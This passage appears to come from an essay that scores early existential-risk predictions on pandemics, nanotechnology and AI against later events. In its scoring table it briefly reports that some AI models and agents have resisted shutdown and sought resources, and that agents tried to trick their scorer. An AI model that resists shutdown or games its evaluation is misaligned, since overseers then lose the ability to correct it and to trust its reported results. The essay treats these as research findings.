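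Bostrom's case for fearing engineered germs rested on the Australian mouse virus, which killed half of even the vaccinated mice. The tools have since become more powerful. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA, and biologists now also worry about mirror life. But nobody has released a germ of the kind he described, and defences have improved too, with several COVID-19 vaccines ready within a year. The evidence that someone could make a dangerous virus is now better, but there is still very little evidence about whether one could kill everybody.

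COVID-19 was most informative about how governments respond to an epidemic, which the early papers hardly discussed. In 2019 an international index rated the United States and the United Kingdom as the countries best prepared for one. Both then had several times the death rate of South Korea, which had ranked ninth. Bostrom had sensibly recommended disease monitoring, stockpiles and quarantine rehearsals, but a country's plans and laboratories turned out to be a poor guide to how well its government would use them. This supports the researchers who study vulnerability and response as well as the hazard.

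### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Main basis | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of nanotechnology is the likeliest cause of sudden extinction | Speculative engineering | Nobody is known to have built the machines | Not refuted, but looks badly ranked |
| Accidental "gray goo" is a smaller worry than misuse | Speculative engineering | Drexler came to a similar view in 2004 | Reasonable, but untested |
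| Advanced AI will resist shutdown and seek resources unless someone prevents it | Conceptual reasoning | Some models and agents have done so | Partly borne out, though the cause is disputed |
| AI will protect its measure of success from corruption | Conceptual reasoning | Agents tried to trick their scorer | Looks wrong so far |
| Modern life makes a global pandemic more likely | Epidemiology | COVID-19 spread worldwide within months | Borne out, but not original |
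| A biological attack or accident will cause a million casualties by 2020 | Rees's judgement | The origin of COVID-19 is disputed | Unresolved |
| An engineered germ could cause extinction | Biology, extended by speculation | Better tools and defences, but no such release | Open |

The AI prediction is the best result for the armchair method, because Omohundro and Bostrom reached it by reasoning and the behaviour later appeared in real systems. But picking out the successes afterwards can give them too much credit. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists 23 ways for humanity's future to go wrong, including four entries for "something unforeseen", which would cover almost anything. If someone makes ten unrelated predictions, each with a 20% chance of looking right by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. A critic who remembers only nanotechnology makes a similar mistake by picking out a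 failure. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament avoided both problems by fixing their questions and deadlines before anyone knew the answers.
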